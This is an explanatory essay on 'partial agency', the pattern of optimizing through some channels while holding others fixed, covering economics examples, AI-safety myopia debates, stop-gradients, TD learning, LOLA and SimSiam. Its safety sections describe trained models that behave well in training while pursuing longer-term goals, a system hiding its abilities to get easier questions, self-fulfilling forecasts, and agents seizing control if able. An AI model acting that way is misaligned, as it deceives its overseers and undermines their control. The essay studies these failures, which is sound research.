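# Partial Agency: Optimizing Some Variables While Treating Others as Fixed

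## What partial agency is, with a worked example

Partial agency means optimizing a payoff through some of the channels by which a choice affects it, while treating whatever runs through the other channels as fixed. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. For example, an economist is a partial agent if publishing a forecast of a bank run could start one, but the economist still tries only to forecast accurately. So is a large grain producer that decides how much to sell taking today's price as given, even though its sales push the price down. The contrasting ideal is full agency, which means optimizing through every channel.

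The term "partial agency" comes from 2019 research on AI safety. The pattern is much older, and economics, game theory and the theory of knowledge each have their own versions. A little calculus is enough to state what they share.

### One payoff, two channels

Let x be the agent's choice and let y be something that responds to it, so that y = g(x). The payoff U(x, y) then depends on x twice, once directly and once through y. When x moves a little, the chain rule gives the change in payoff per unit of x:

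U_x + U_y · g'(x)

Here U_x is the effect of x on the payoff with y held fixed, U_y is the effect of y on the payoff, and g'(x) is how strongly y responds to x. (An agent with many numbers to adjust has one such slope for each. The list of slopes is the gradient, and most machine learning consists of taking small steps along it.) A full optimizer looks for the x at which the whole expression is zero, while a partial optimizer looks for the x at which U_x alone is zero.

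That leaves open which value of y to use, since U_x usually depends on y. The standard requirement is that y be the value the choice produces, y = g(x). The solution is then a fixed point, where the agent chooses x given y, y responds, and the agent has no reason to change x. In game theory terms, x is a best response to y, meaning the choice that gives the highest utility when y is held fixed.

The same split appears in algorithms for environments that react to the learner. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study games in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. The leader uses the total derivative, which includes the effect of its move on the follower's reply. A player in a simultaneous game would use only the first term, which holds the other player's move fixed. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive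 Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, make the same split for predictive models that change the data they later receive, such as a spam filter that spammers adapt to. They write the model's error as a function of two arguments, the model being evaluated and the model that shaped the data, so the gradient divides into a standard term and an "indirect effect". *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates the same two roles.

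### The example in numbers

Take U = xy − x²/2 and g(x) = 6 − x. We can read x as the quantity a firm sells, y as the price, and x²/2 as the cost of production. The price falls as the firm sells more.

If the firm treats y as fixed, it sets U_x = y − x to zero, so x = y. Together with y = 6 − x, this gives x = 3 and y = 3, for a payoff of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If the firm accounts for how y changes with x, it maximizes x(6 − x) − x²/2 = 6x − 3x²/2. The slope is 6 − 3x, so x = 2 and y = 4, and the payoff is 8 − 2 = 6.

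At the fixed point, x = 3, the firm considers cutting sales to 2. Holding the price at 3, it expects the cut to earn 6 − 2 = 4, less than its current 4.5, so it keeps sales at 3. The cut would actually earn 6, because the price would rise to 4. Suppose the firm instead starts at the better point, x = 2 and y = 4. Holding the price at 4, it calculates that selling 4 units would earn 8. When it sells 4 units, the price drops to 2 and it earns nothing. If it kept jumping to its best response, its sales would alternate between 2 and 4 forever, whereas small steps in the direction of U_x would bring them to 3. So partial optimization can move the firm from a higher payoff to a lower one.

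Treating a variable as fixed when it responds to your choices can wipe out the entire payoff. Hamaguchi and colleagues describe a seller who picks a profit margin and earns that margin times the number of sales, and they warn against raising prices while ignoring the fall in sales. Suppose sales equal 6 minus the margin. A seller who treats sales as fixed always expects a higher margin to earn more, so they keep raising it until it reaches 6 and nobody buys. A seller who accounts for the fall in sales stops at 3 and earns 9.

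Counting the response never does worse, provided the agent has g right, because the fixed point is itself one of the options from which a full optimizer picks the best. For games this is a textbook result, which *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) takes from Başar and Olsder: when the follower has a single best reply, a leader who anticipates it does better than at the Nash equilibrium, where each player best-responds to the other. (Strictly, the leader does at least as well. The two coincide if the second term of the derivative happens to vanish.)

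### Ignorance, lack of influence, and partial agency

An agent may leave a channel out of its calculations for quite different reasons, and only one of them is partial agency.

If the agent has no influence through the channel, then g'(x) = 0, the second term is zero, and partial and full optimization lead to the same choice. A household buying a loaf of bread is close to this case. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event "unriggable" when its probability is the same whatever the agent does.

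Alternatively, the firm may not know about the channel. If it believes the price is set elsewhere and keeps adjusting its sales to the price it sees, it can also end up at x = 3. This firm differs in that it moves to x = 2 once it learns the curve g.

A partial agent already knows the demand curve. When asked what the price would be if it sold 2 units, it correctly answers 4, but it continues to sell 3 units. Its model of the world includes the effect of its sales on the price, but it doesn't use that effect when choosing how much to sell.

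People try to build this last combination on purpose. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert venue that is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot is rewarded for both jobs together, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One of their remedies makes the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, rather than on whether the customer actually has one. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. It still knows that wristbands lead to drink sales, since the paper assumes that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world, but handing out extra wristbands no longer increases its reward.

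An agent may also move a variable that it has no incentive to move. In the worked example, the partial optimizer's choice of 3 lowers the price from 6 to 3, a larger drop than the full optimizer causes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes this point about content recommenders that could score better by making their users' preferences more predictable. The paper proposes an objective that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through those preferences. An agent trained on this objective has no incentive to change what users want but may still do so as a side effect, so the paper recommends the method only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

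Their version also uses a different value of y. It holds the variable at the value it would have taken under some default action, which may differ from the value that results from the chosen action. If the default in the worked example is to sell nothing, the price is held at 6. The best choice at that price is to sell 6, but this lowers the actual price to 0, for a payoff of −18. An instruction to treat y as fixed therefore has to specify the value. The fixed-point requirement at least guarantees that the agent assumes the y that actually results from its action.

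### Where the idea came from

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "partial agency" in late September 2019 in a post called *Partial Agency*. Three people had been using three different words for what looked to Demski like the same thing. The post opens a six-post sequence of the same name, which Demski set up that October.

Evan Hubinger's word for this was "myopia". *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, 2019), published in August of that year, describes a myopic agent as one that considers how best to answer the current question without considering long-term consequences. Myopia was attractive for safety because a system that behaves well now in order to misbehave later must expect to gain something later, and a myopic system gives no weight to later gains.

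Scott Garrabrant called this "stop-gradients", after a programming instruction used in training neural networks. The instruction makes the program use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when calculating how to adjust the network. Hubinger credits Garrabrant with the analogy and illustrates it with an agent that keeps an internal model of the world. When the model doesn't match the world, the agent revises the model and never changes the world to fit it, though either change would remove the mismatch. Demski called this "directionality".

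In machine learning, training adjusts a program's internal numbers to improve a score that the designers choose, called the training objective. In supervised learning, the score measures how well the program's answers match the correct answers for a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward that the program's actions earn, usually including rewards that arrive some steps later. All three words concern a gap between what the score depends on and what training pushes the program to do about it.

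*Partial Agency* lists cases well beyond machine learning. In the terms used here they look like this:

| Case | What the agent optimizes through | What it treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted choice | Effects on near rewards | Effects on later rewards |
| Acting on what one has already observed | Outcomes given the observation | The effect of one's general policy on situations that now seem settled |
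| Forming beliefs | The belief | The world the belief is about |
| Pursuing values | The world | The values themselves |
| Accepting correction | One's own work on a task | People's decisions, such as whether to press an off button |
| Causal decision theory | What the act brings about | What others have already predicted about the act |

The collection is loose, and readers questioned it at once. The researcher Wei Dai commented that a system can be myopic without being directional. A program that cares only about its score on the present question is myopic, but if it were capable enough, it might overwrite the stored correct answer to match its own, which would change the world to fit the belief. Demski agreed that the two notions were not equivalent and that myopia was probably the weaker condition. Rohin Shah, another researcher, doubted that belief belonged on the list at all. Shah argued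 that nobody wants to minimize the distance between belief and reality for its own sake, so the useful distinction there is between goals and means to goals. Demski accepted that accuracy is usually a means, but replied that this does not explain why, even as a means, it works by changing beliefs rather than the world.

The post calls the division into partial and full agency "very crude" and the concept "probably confused". Demski wrote that it seems odd to call an agent partial because it declines to tamper with its own values or because it prefers to get rewards soon. *Defining Myopia* (2019), a later post in the sequence, describes full agency as a "perhaps imaginary" limit of less and less myopia.

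One difficulty is that an agent is partial only relative to some payoff. The choice x = 3 is suboptimal if the payoff is U(x, g(x)), but optimal if the payoff is 3x − x²/2, the profit when the price really is fixed at 3. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell which payoff the agent has. Similarly, an agent that won't tamper with its values isn't partial if its payoff is how well the world goes by its current values, because tampering would gain it nothing. The concept is useful when there are independent grounds for saying what the payoff is, such as a firm's accounts or the score that designers wrote down for a program in training.

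### The puzzle

Partial agency is also hard to understand in those cases. Evolution, markets and machine learning all retain what does well and discard what does badly. A firm that sells 2 units earns 6 and a firm in the same position that sells 3 earns 4.5, so we would expect a process that selects for payoff to replace the second with the first. It is unclear why such a process would produce anything that leaves payoff unclaimed, and Demski called this the partial agency paradox. Restricting selection to certain channels does not obviously resolve it, because a process that does not respond to the other channels seems unable to stop anyone from exploiting them.

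The answer matters to theorists who want agents to use more of their influence, for instance to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a player who reasons as they do. It also matters to those who want agents that will not use certain kinds of influence, such as manipulating their overseers. Demski had long leaned toward the first camp because he thought that agents tend toward full agency in the long run and that this pressure would probably defeat attempts to engineer partial agency. He saw the question differently after noticing that partial agency is everywhere in nature and is exactly what one wants for beliefs. His tentative answer was that learning processes reward partial optimization by default, and he knew of no setup that rewards full optimization.

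## Myopia as partial agency over time

When an agent makes a series of decisions, each one can affect much later rewards. For example, a student who skips a lecture gains a free afternoon but loses marks in the exam. Myopia is partial agency over time, in which the agent leaves some of these later rewards out of a decision or weighs them differently than it will in later decisions.

### A separate set of weights for each decision

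Demski tried to make this exact with what he called a generalized objective. Let r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on be the rewards that follow decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Decision n gives reward i a weight f_n(i), and the agent makes decision n so as to maximize

f_n(1)·r_1 + f_n(2)·r_2 + f_n(3)·r_3 + …

An ordinary objective has one list of weights, which every decision shares. In a generalized objective, each decision can have its own list. Most familiar attitudes to the future fit this form, with zero weight on rewards already past. (An episode, in the table, is one self-contained run of a task, such as a game of chess.)

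| Objective | Weight that decision n gives to reward i, for i ≥ n | Consistent over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | No |
| Episodic | 1 if n and i fall in the same episode, otherwise 0 | Only within an episode |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if i comes before a set date, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1/(1 + i − n) | No |
| Exponential discounting | c^(i − n), with c between 0 and 1 | Yes |

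An agent is consistent if its later decisions carry out the plans that its earlier decisions favored. Multiplying all of one decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't change what that decision picks. So the agent is consistent if f_n(i), the weight that decision n gives to reward at date i, equals α_n · w(i), where w depends only on i and α_n is a positive scale factor. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that this condition is also necessary. In the proof, the agent chooses between two rewards at different dates, sized so that decision 1 is exactly indifferent. A later decision that weighs the two dates in a different ratio will prefer one of the rewards, so the agent's plans can change.

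Exponential weights pass the test because c^(i − n) equals c^(−n) times c^i. This means that the relative importance of two future rewards stays the same as the agent approaches them, as *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) puts it. Under hyperbolic weights, their relative importance shifts. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. The hyperbolic weights in the table reproduce this switch. At the start, the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2, but 30 days later they are worth 55 and 100. An exponential discounter values the larger sum at 1.1c times the smaller one on both dates, so it never switches.

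The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only consistent choice. That doesn't make it a requirement of rationality. Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting in 1937, chose it because it was easy to work with and called its assumptions arbitrary.

Demski suggested calling a generalized objective myopic when it is not consistent. Oddly, this definition excludes an exponential discounter with c = 0.01, which gives the next step almost no weight, but includes a hyperbolic discounter, which gives some weight to rewards centuries away. Absolute myopia also counts as myopic, since reward 2 has no weight in decision 1 and all the weight in decision 2. But this conflict is mild because an absolutely myopic agent making decision 1 is indifferent to decision 2, so it has no reason to bind its later self, unlike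 a hyperbolic discounter.

An agent that looks a short way ahead can do worse than one that considers only the current reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can, at each step, either collect a payment or wait for a larger one. The payment is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current reward and the next one decides at the first step to wait and collect 2/3. At the second step it sees that it could get 3/4 at the next, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with c = 0.9 collects at the third step, as it planned from the start. An absolutely myopic agent takes the 1/2 immediately.

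Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a horizon that recedes as they play. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games have payoffs like these. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in exponential weights, can leave the agent only slightly worse off.

### Refusing Pareto improvements

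Demski's other definition is based on the agent's behavior rather than its weights. Under this definition, an agent is myopic if it refuses some Pareto improvements, which here are changes to its decisions that raise at least one reward and lower none. The agent that waits forever is a clear example, since collecting at any step would raise one reward from zero and leave the others unchanged.

The two definitions are related because an agent that takes every Pareto improvement behaves as if all its decisions shared one list of weights. (The standard argument assumes the agent can randomize between plans.) The Pareto definition is broader because it also applies to agents whose aims nobody can write down as weights. But, as Demski pointed out, it describes a myopic agent only by what the agent fails to do. It is also hard to apply to an agent that is still learning about its situation and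 so can't yet know which improvements exist.

The Pareto definition can also miss absolute myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on using myopic agents for AI safety, describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode. An absolutely myopic agent always presses it, so it gets 1 in the first episode and −9 in every later one. If it never pressed, it would get 0 in every episode, which is worse in the first and better in all the others, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement. No other change is one either, because the first press the agent skips lowers its reward in that episode. An exponential discounter with c below 0.1 would also press every time, so the behavior fits a shared list of weights even though the absolutely myopic agent has none.

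The weights alone don't determine what the agent will do, because the best choice for each decision can depend on the others. Demski therefore looked for an equilibrium, in which each decision is best given the rest. He added that the decisions must not be coordinated with one another. If they were coordinated to leave the button alone, each one after the first would gain 9, and the agent would start to act as if it had a single long-term objective.

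Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect without any bargaining. In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 from every time step after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point, it expects to lose more than the 1 it gains by pressing. So it doesn't press the button, even though it cares only about its current reward.

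### Rewards and the routes to them

The weights f_n(i) record which rewards a decision counts. They don't record how the decision affects those rewards, and this matters most for predictors.

An absolutely myopic forecaster cares only about its score on today's question, so it won't give a bad forecast today to make tomorrow's question easier. But if today's question is whether a bank run will happen, and a confident "yes" would start one, that forecast may well get the best score available today. The forecaster would then choose it, even though no later reward affects its decision.

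In the two-channel notation, x is the forecast, y is the depositors' response, and today's reward depends on both. An agent can therefore be absolutely myopic across time and still be a full optimizer within each step. It ignores the depositors' response only if it treats y as fixed, and no choice of weights on r_1, r_2 and r_3 will make it do that.

Myopia over time is therefore the weaker condition, as Demski had granted to Dai. But Demski thought that a predictor that ignores how its forecasts affect the world is also myopic. A predictor that never steers the world toward its forecasts also never makes later questions easier for itself, because it could only do that by changing the world.

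The Pareto definition does cover the bank example, since it can count the forecaster's refusal to pick a self-fulfilling forecast as passing up a gain. Generalized objectives also leave out some farsighted aims. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an infinite future can't give any single reward a positive weight, because no single reward changes the average.

### Memory and independent data

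Myopia is distinct from the assumption, common in training methods, that examples are independent draws from the same source, though the two are easy to confuse. If the assumption holds, the answer to one example does not affect the next, so a strategy that spans several examples has no advantage and a myopic agent loses nothing by its myopia. Demski at first accepted Shah's explanation of partial agency, which was based on this assumption, but soon decided that the two ideas were separate.

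When data points depend on one another, a myopic agent can still have a long memory, because myopia concerns which future rewards the agent counts, not what it uses from the past. For example, tomorrow's weather depends on today's, and a good forecaster uses decades of records, but can still make each forecast only to get tomorrow right. It is less common for an agent to have no memory and still count distant rewards, but a chess player who looks only at the current board and forgets the earlier moves can play for a win forty moves away.

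*Myopia Mythology*, a 2025 post by Demski, argues that farsighted agents need myopic parts. To plan, an agent needs a model of the world, and the model works by giving the best possible answer to each question in isolation. The post also ranks agents from extremely myopic to extremely farsighted and places the danger in the middle, where agents are shortsighted enough to ruin the planet for a quick gain but capable of taking it over. Demski presented the ranking as mythology, not a worked-out theory. One reader asked for a more rigorous case and pointed out that very myopic helpers have drawbacks too, since a bureaucracy sometimes works better when its staff can make exceptions to the rules.

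### Objectives over the world, over experience and over outputs

Hubinger wanted myopia as a safety property but thought even absolute myopia was not enough. In a reply to Demski, he distinguished three things an agent's objective can be about: the state of the world, the agent's experience, and the agent's output.

Hubinger argued that an objective about the world too easily leads to full agency. For example, an agent that values its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the right experiences. He wanted an objective about the output alone, so that an answer's rating would not depend on what happens after the agent gives it. Another commenter added that "output" has to mean the answer as the program formally defines it, because a goal about the memory cells that store the answer would still be a goal about the world.

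Demski objected that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs. Suppose an agent values world states according to U(s). For each possible output a, define V(a) as the agent's expected value of U(s) if it outputs a. V is a function of the output, and an agent that maximizes V does exactly what the original agent does. Hubinger agreed. He had considered requiring the function to be simple, but he didn't think simplicity was the right test. He wanted a function whose calculation doesn't involve the output's consequences.

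The distinction is therefore about how an agent arrives at its ranking. Two programs could answer "What is 17 × 23?" by ranking possible answers in different ways. One ranks them by how close they are to 391, and the other by how much it predicts they will please the user. Both programs answer 391 when correct answers please the user. If the user has miscalculated, only the second program might give a different answer.

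*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a 2021 post, develops the idea more formally. It sorts objectives by whether they concern the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. It also contrasts agents that choose actions for their consequences with "structural" agents, which try to implement a particular function from inputs to outputs. Some structural agents behave exactly like absolutely myopic agents that value their own actions, but they make decisions differently. The post warns that an agent that cares about consequences isn't safe just because it has a short horizon, since it would still take over the world if it could do so fast enough.

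Structural agents can still have an incentive to influence the world, even when their objective was supposed to exclude it. Suppose an agent's objective is to answer questions as a wise human would, averaged over the questions people actually ask. People ask harder questions of a system they know to be capable, so the agent can raise its average by hiding its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions.

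### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Training is myopic if the feedback on each action counts only the immediate reward. Cognition is myopic if the trained system considers only the immediate reward when it chooses an action. *Open Problems with Myopia* stresses that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and that nobody yet has a precise account of myopic cognition. The post uses "reward" for what the training process gives the system and "utility" for what the system is internally trying to maximize. Designers set the reward directly but influence the utility only through training.

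*Partial Agency* describes two ways the results can diverge from what the designers intended. Both involve an inner optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The model might give myopic answers on all the training examples while having longer-term goals, for instance because it expects good answers now to help it pursue those goals later. Or it might be properly myopic but have a goal very different from the intended one.

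Behavior alone can't rule out either case, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and 0 to everything else. An agent whose only goal at each moment is to leave the button alone never presses it, yet is absolutely myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia* also considers an agent whose momentary goal is to do well in the training process itself, which would perform well in training and still be unsafe. The post considers such an agent unlikely, because its goal is more complicated than most training objectives and gradual improvement in training probably wouldn't lead to it.

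Tests can still narrow down the possibilities. A farsighted system can't show its farsightedness when episodes are fully separate, but it can when something links them, as the button does. Experimenters have run tests of this kind on trained systems. If a system that understands the button and cares about reward refuses to press it, something other than the current reward is probably affecting its choice. A press is weaker evidence, since an absolutely myopic agent, a steep exponential discounter and an agent that just likes pressing buttons would all press it.

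## Stop-gradients and alternating optimization in machine learning

Programmers can make a training process ignore a channel with a single instruction, the stop-gradient. They often do so because, in several common settings, leaving a channel out of the gradient calculation gives better results than including it.

### The stop-gradient operator

In the forward pass, a training program computes the score from its current parameters. In the backward pass, it applies the chain rule along every path from a parameter to the score to compute how a small change in the parameter would change the score. A stop-gradient, written sg(y), passes on the value of y in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass, so paths through sg(y) contribute nothing to the computed change.

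No ordinary function can return its input and also have a derivative of zero, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson therefore treat sg as shorthand for a software command, such as stop_gradient in TensorFlow or detach in PyTorch. They note that the chain rule still gives valid results when sg appears in a formula.

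The firm in the earlier example sells x units at a price of 6 − x, for a profit of x(6 − x) − x²/2. A stop-gradient around the price changes this to x·sg(6 − x) − x²/2. The value at each x is the same, but the slope is now (6 − x) − x = 6 − 2x, so training settles at the partial optimizer's choice, x = 3, instead of at x = 2. The program recomputes the price after every step, so the price it holds fixed always matches the current x.

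The result depends on where the programmer puts the stop-gradient. If it goes around the quantity sold instead, the profit is sg(x)·(6 − x) − sg(x)²/2 and the slope is −x. The program then responds only to the effect of its sales on the price, so it cuts sales to zero.

### Temporal-difference learning

Stop-gradients are standard in reinforcement learning, where a program often has to estimate the value of a situation, or state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning lets the program update this estimate before the task ends, without waiting to see what it earned. Suppose a commuter expects to get home in 30 minutes, but after 10 minutes sees a traffic jam and expects to need another 35. The commuter can already tell that 45 minutes would have been a better first estimate.

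If the program moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the TD error is

r + c·V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the program's value estimate and c is the discount factor. The target, r + c·V(s′), contains another of the program's own estimates. There are two ways to reduce the error: move V(s) toward the target or move the target toward V(s). TD learning puts a stop-gradient on the target, so it only does the first. Researchers call this a semi-gradient method. A residual-gradient method differentiates the squared error in full, so it does both.

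A small textbook example called A-split shows the difference. Every episode starts in state A, which leads equally often to B and to C. B gives a reward of 1 and C gives 0, and the episode then ends. There is no discounting, so the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

| Method | A | B | C | Average squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target held fixed | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Differentiating through the target | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

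With the target held fixed, B's estimate moves to 1 because the reward from B is always 1. C's estimate moves to 0, and A's moves to their average, 1/2. The next state is worth either 1 or 0, so A's estimate then misses its target by 1/2 in every episode, and nothing the program could learn about A would prevent this.

The full gradient reduces this error by changing the estimates for B and C. Lowering B to 3/4 replaces one error of 1/2 with two errors of 1/4, one on the step into B and one on the step out. The squares of the two smaller errors add up to 1/8, which is less than the 1/4 from squaring the single larger error. So the program assigns B a value of 3/4, even though B has led to a reward of 1 every time.

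Full optimization necessarily achieves the lower error here, but the designers want accurate values, and the squared TD error is only a proxy for that. The firm lost money by ignoring a channel because profit was its real aim. In A-split, using the ignored channel would only lower the error without making the values more accurate.

We could try to fix the objective by averaging the TD errors from each state before squaring them. At A, the errors of +1/2 and −1/2 cancel, so the true values are optimal again. However, an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient requires two independent samples of what follows the same state. A program can get these from a simulator, but usually not from the real world.

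The fix also fails when the program can't tell some states apart. Suppose one starting state always leads to B and another always leads to C, but the two look identical to the program. Each step is now deterministic, so no errors cancel, and the full gradient again gives 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. TD learning still gives 1 and 0.

Holding the target fixed can prevent training from converging. Suppose a program has a single parameter w and values one state at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so w should be 0. With a discount factor of c = 0.9, the target for the earlier state is 1.8w. If w starts at 1, the program raises it toward 1.8, but this also raises the target. If the program trains only on this step, w grows forever. Following the full gradient would bring w down to 0, because the full gradient accounts for how w changes the target. TD learning would also reach 0 if it trained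 equally often on the step out of the later state, which ends the episode with no reward. Divergence is most likely when the training data overrepresent some steps, as they can when a program learns from behavior other than its own.

*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) describes TD as the most widely used algorithm for learning values, even though it doesn't follow the gradient of any known objective. Full gradients can still work better in some settings. In *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2019) added a stabilizing technique to a residual method and applied it to DDPG, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Their version clearly outperformed ordinary DDPG on a common set of control tasks. So holding the target fixed isn't always better, even though A-split shows what can go wrong with differentiating through it.

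### Alternating optimization

In alternating optimization, a program adjusts one set of variables while holding another fixed, then switches them. Each step is partial optimization because it ignores how the other set will change in response. Whether this does harm depends on whether both steps optimize the same objective.

K-means sorts data into k clusters by alternating between two steps. One assigns each data point to the nearest cluster center, and the other moves each center to the average of its points. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the centers start at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts 2, 9 and 10 together, giving a sum of squared distances from the points to their centers of 113. Moving that cluster's center to 7 reduces the sum to 38. Reassigning the point 2 to the other center reduces it to 14, and moving the centers to 1.5 and 9.5 reduces it to 1.

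The step that moves the centers does not depend on the reassignment that follows. But reassignment cannot raise the same sum, so neither step undoes the other's progress. There are finitely many ways to assign the points, so the process must stop.

Alternating optimization may stop at a poor solution. In k-means clustering, suppose the points are the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, and the two centers are at the middle of the top and bottom edges. Each point is already assigned to its nearest center and each center is at the average of its points, so nothing moves. The sum of squared distances is 16, but centers at the middle of the left and right edges would give a sum of 1. Reaching that solution would require changing the assignments and the centers together.

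Expectation-maximization extends the idea to uncertain membership. For example, a program might have a list of heights from two groups of people, but the list doesn't record who belongs to which group. The program uses its current estimate of each group's average to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group. Then it uses those probabilities to re-estimate the averages. Both steps improve the same measure of how well the model fits, so the fit never gets worse.

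This guarantee does not hold when the two steps optimize different objectives. Suppose one player chooses x to maximize xy and another chooses y to maximize −xy, each from the range −1 to 1. If y is positive, the first player picks x = 1. The second player replies with y = −1, the first switches to x = −1, the second switches to y = 1, and the cycle repeats. The only point where neither player can gain by moving alone is x = 0, y = 0, and they never reach it.

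Taking smaller steps doesn't make the players converge. The first player adjusts x to reduce a loss whose slope is y, and the second adjusts y to reduce a loss whose slope is −x. If they move at the same time with step size a, each round multiplies x² + y² by 1 + a², so they spiral outward. If they take turns, they circle the origin without converging to it.

These steps can't be climbing any single function F(x, y). If they were, the slope of F would be y in the x direction and −x in the y direction. For a smooth function, the rate at which the x slope changes with y must equal the rate at which the y slope changes with x, but here the rates are 1 and −1. Because the players aren't climbing a common function, they can return to where they started.

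### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

A learner in such a game could also stop treating the other's choice as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, compared two kinds of learners. A naive learner adjusts its strategy x to raise its payoff U_1(x, y), holding the opponent's current strategy y fixed. The alternative, which they named LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take one naive learning step. The size and direction of that step depend on x, so the learner tries to raise

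U_1(x, y + Δ(x))

where Δ(x) is the opponent's expected step. A LOLA learner therefore chooses x partly for its effect on what the opponent learns. It looks only one step ahead, unlike a Stackelberg leader, who anticipates the follower's complete reply.

In the xy game, the first player expects the second to move by −ηx, where η is the second player's step size. The first player's payoff after that step would be x(y − ηx), which has slope y − 2ηx. LOLA instead uses y − ηx because Foerster and colleagues left out one term of the derivative, in effect building a stop-gradient into the method. The remaining −ηx term still pulls x toward zero, and the second player's rule has a similar pull on y. With small enough steps, the players now spiral inward to the center.

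Their experiments show a similar contrast in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, naive learners' strategies did not converge, while LOLA learners reached the equilibrium almost every time.

The best-known result is for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

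Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. The measured probability of tit-for-tat play was 81.0% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive learners.

A naive learner accounts for how its opponent reacts within a game, because those reactions are part of the opponent's strategy, but it ignores that the opponent will revise the strategy after the game. If a learner repays cooperation with cooperation, its opponent's next update will move toward cooperating more. A LOLA learner accounts for this effect when it updates its own strategy, but a naive learner does not.

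In another set of runs, Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learners with each other. The table shows the average payoff per round for the learner named on the left.

| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A learner does better by using LOLA, whichever opponent it faces. The opponent also benefits, since a naive learner gets −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner. Looking further ahead doesn't help. Against a LOLA learner, a learner that models its opponent as a LOLA learner gets −1.17, while one that just uses LOLA gets −1.04.

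These experiments gave each learner access to its opponent's exact strategy. Foerster and colleagues also tried a harder task in which two players, red and blue, collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of the first player's color. Naive learners took coins regardless of color. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own color, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's strategy from its behavior.

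*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents the prisoner's dilemma result as evidence that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes with the right learning rule. But LOLA counts the extra channel inconsistently, because each learner assumes that the other is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each learner expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also move learners away from stable fixed points where they should stay. Counting one more channel helped in these games, but it can create new problems when the model of the response is wrong.

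### Representation collapse

The clearest demonstration of what a stop-gradient can do comes from self-supervised image recognition, in which a network learns from unlabeled images. One approach trains the network to give similar representations (lists of numbers describing an image) to two altered views of the same image, such as two crops with different coloring. The network should then learn to represent what is in the picture and ignore the cropping and coloring.

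This objective has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the network gives every image the same representation. Any two views then match perfectly, but the representation contains no information. Many methods prevent collapse by also training the network to give different images different representations.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that a much simpler method works. In their system, SimSiam, an encoder network processes both views, and a small second network, the predictor, uses the representation of one view to predict that of the other. A stop-gradient on the second view's representation means that training adjusts the prediction to match the target and not the reverse. Each view serves in turn as the target for the other.

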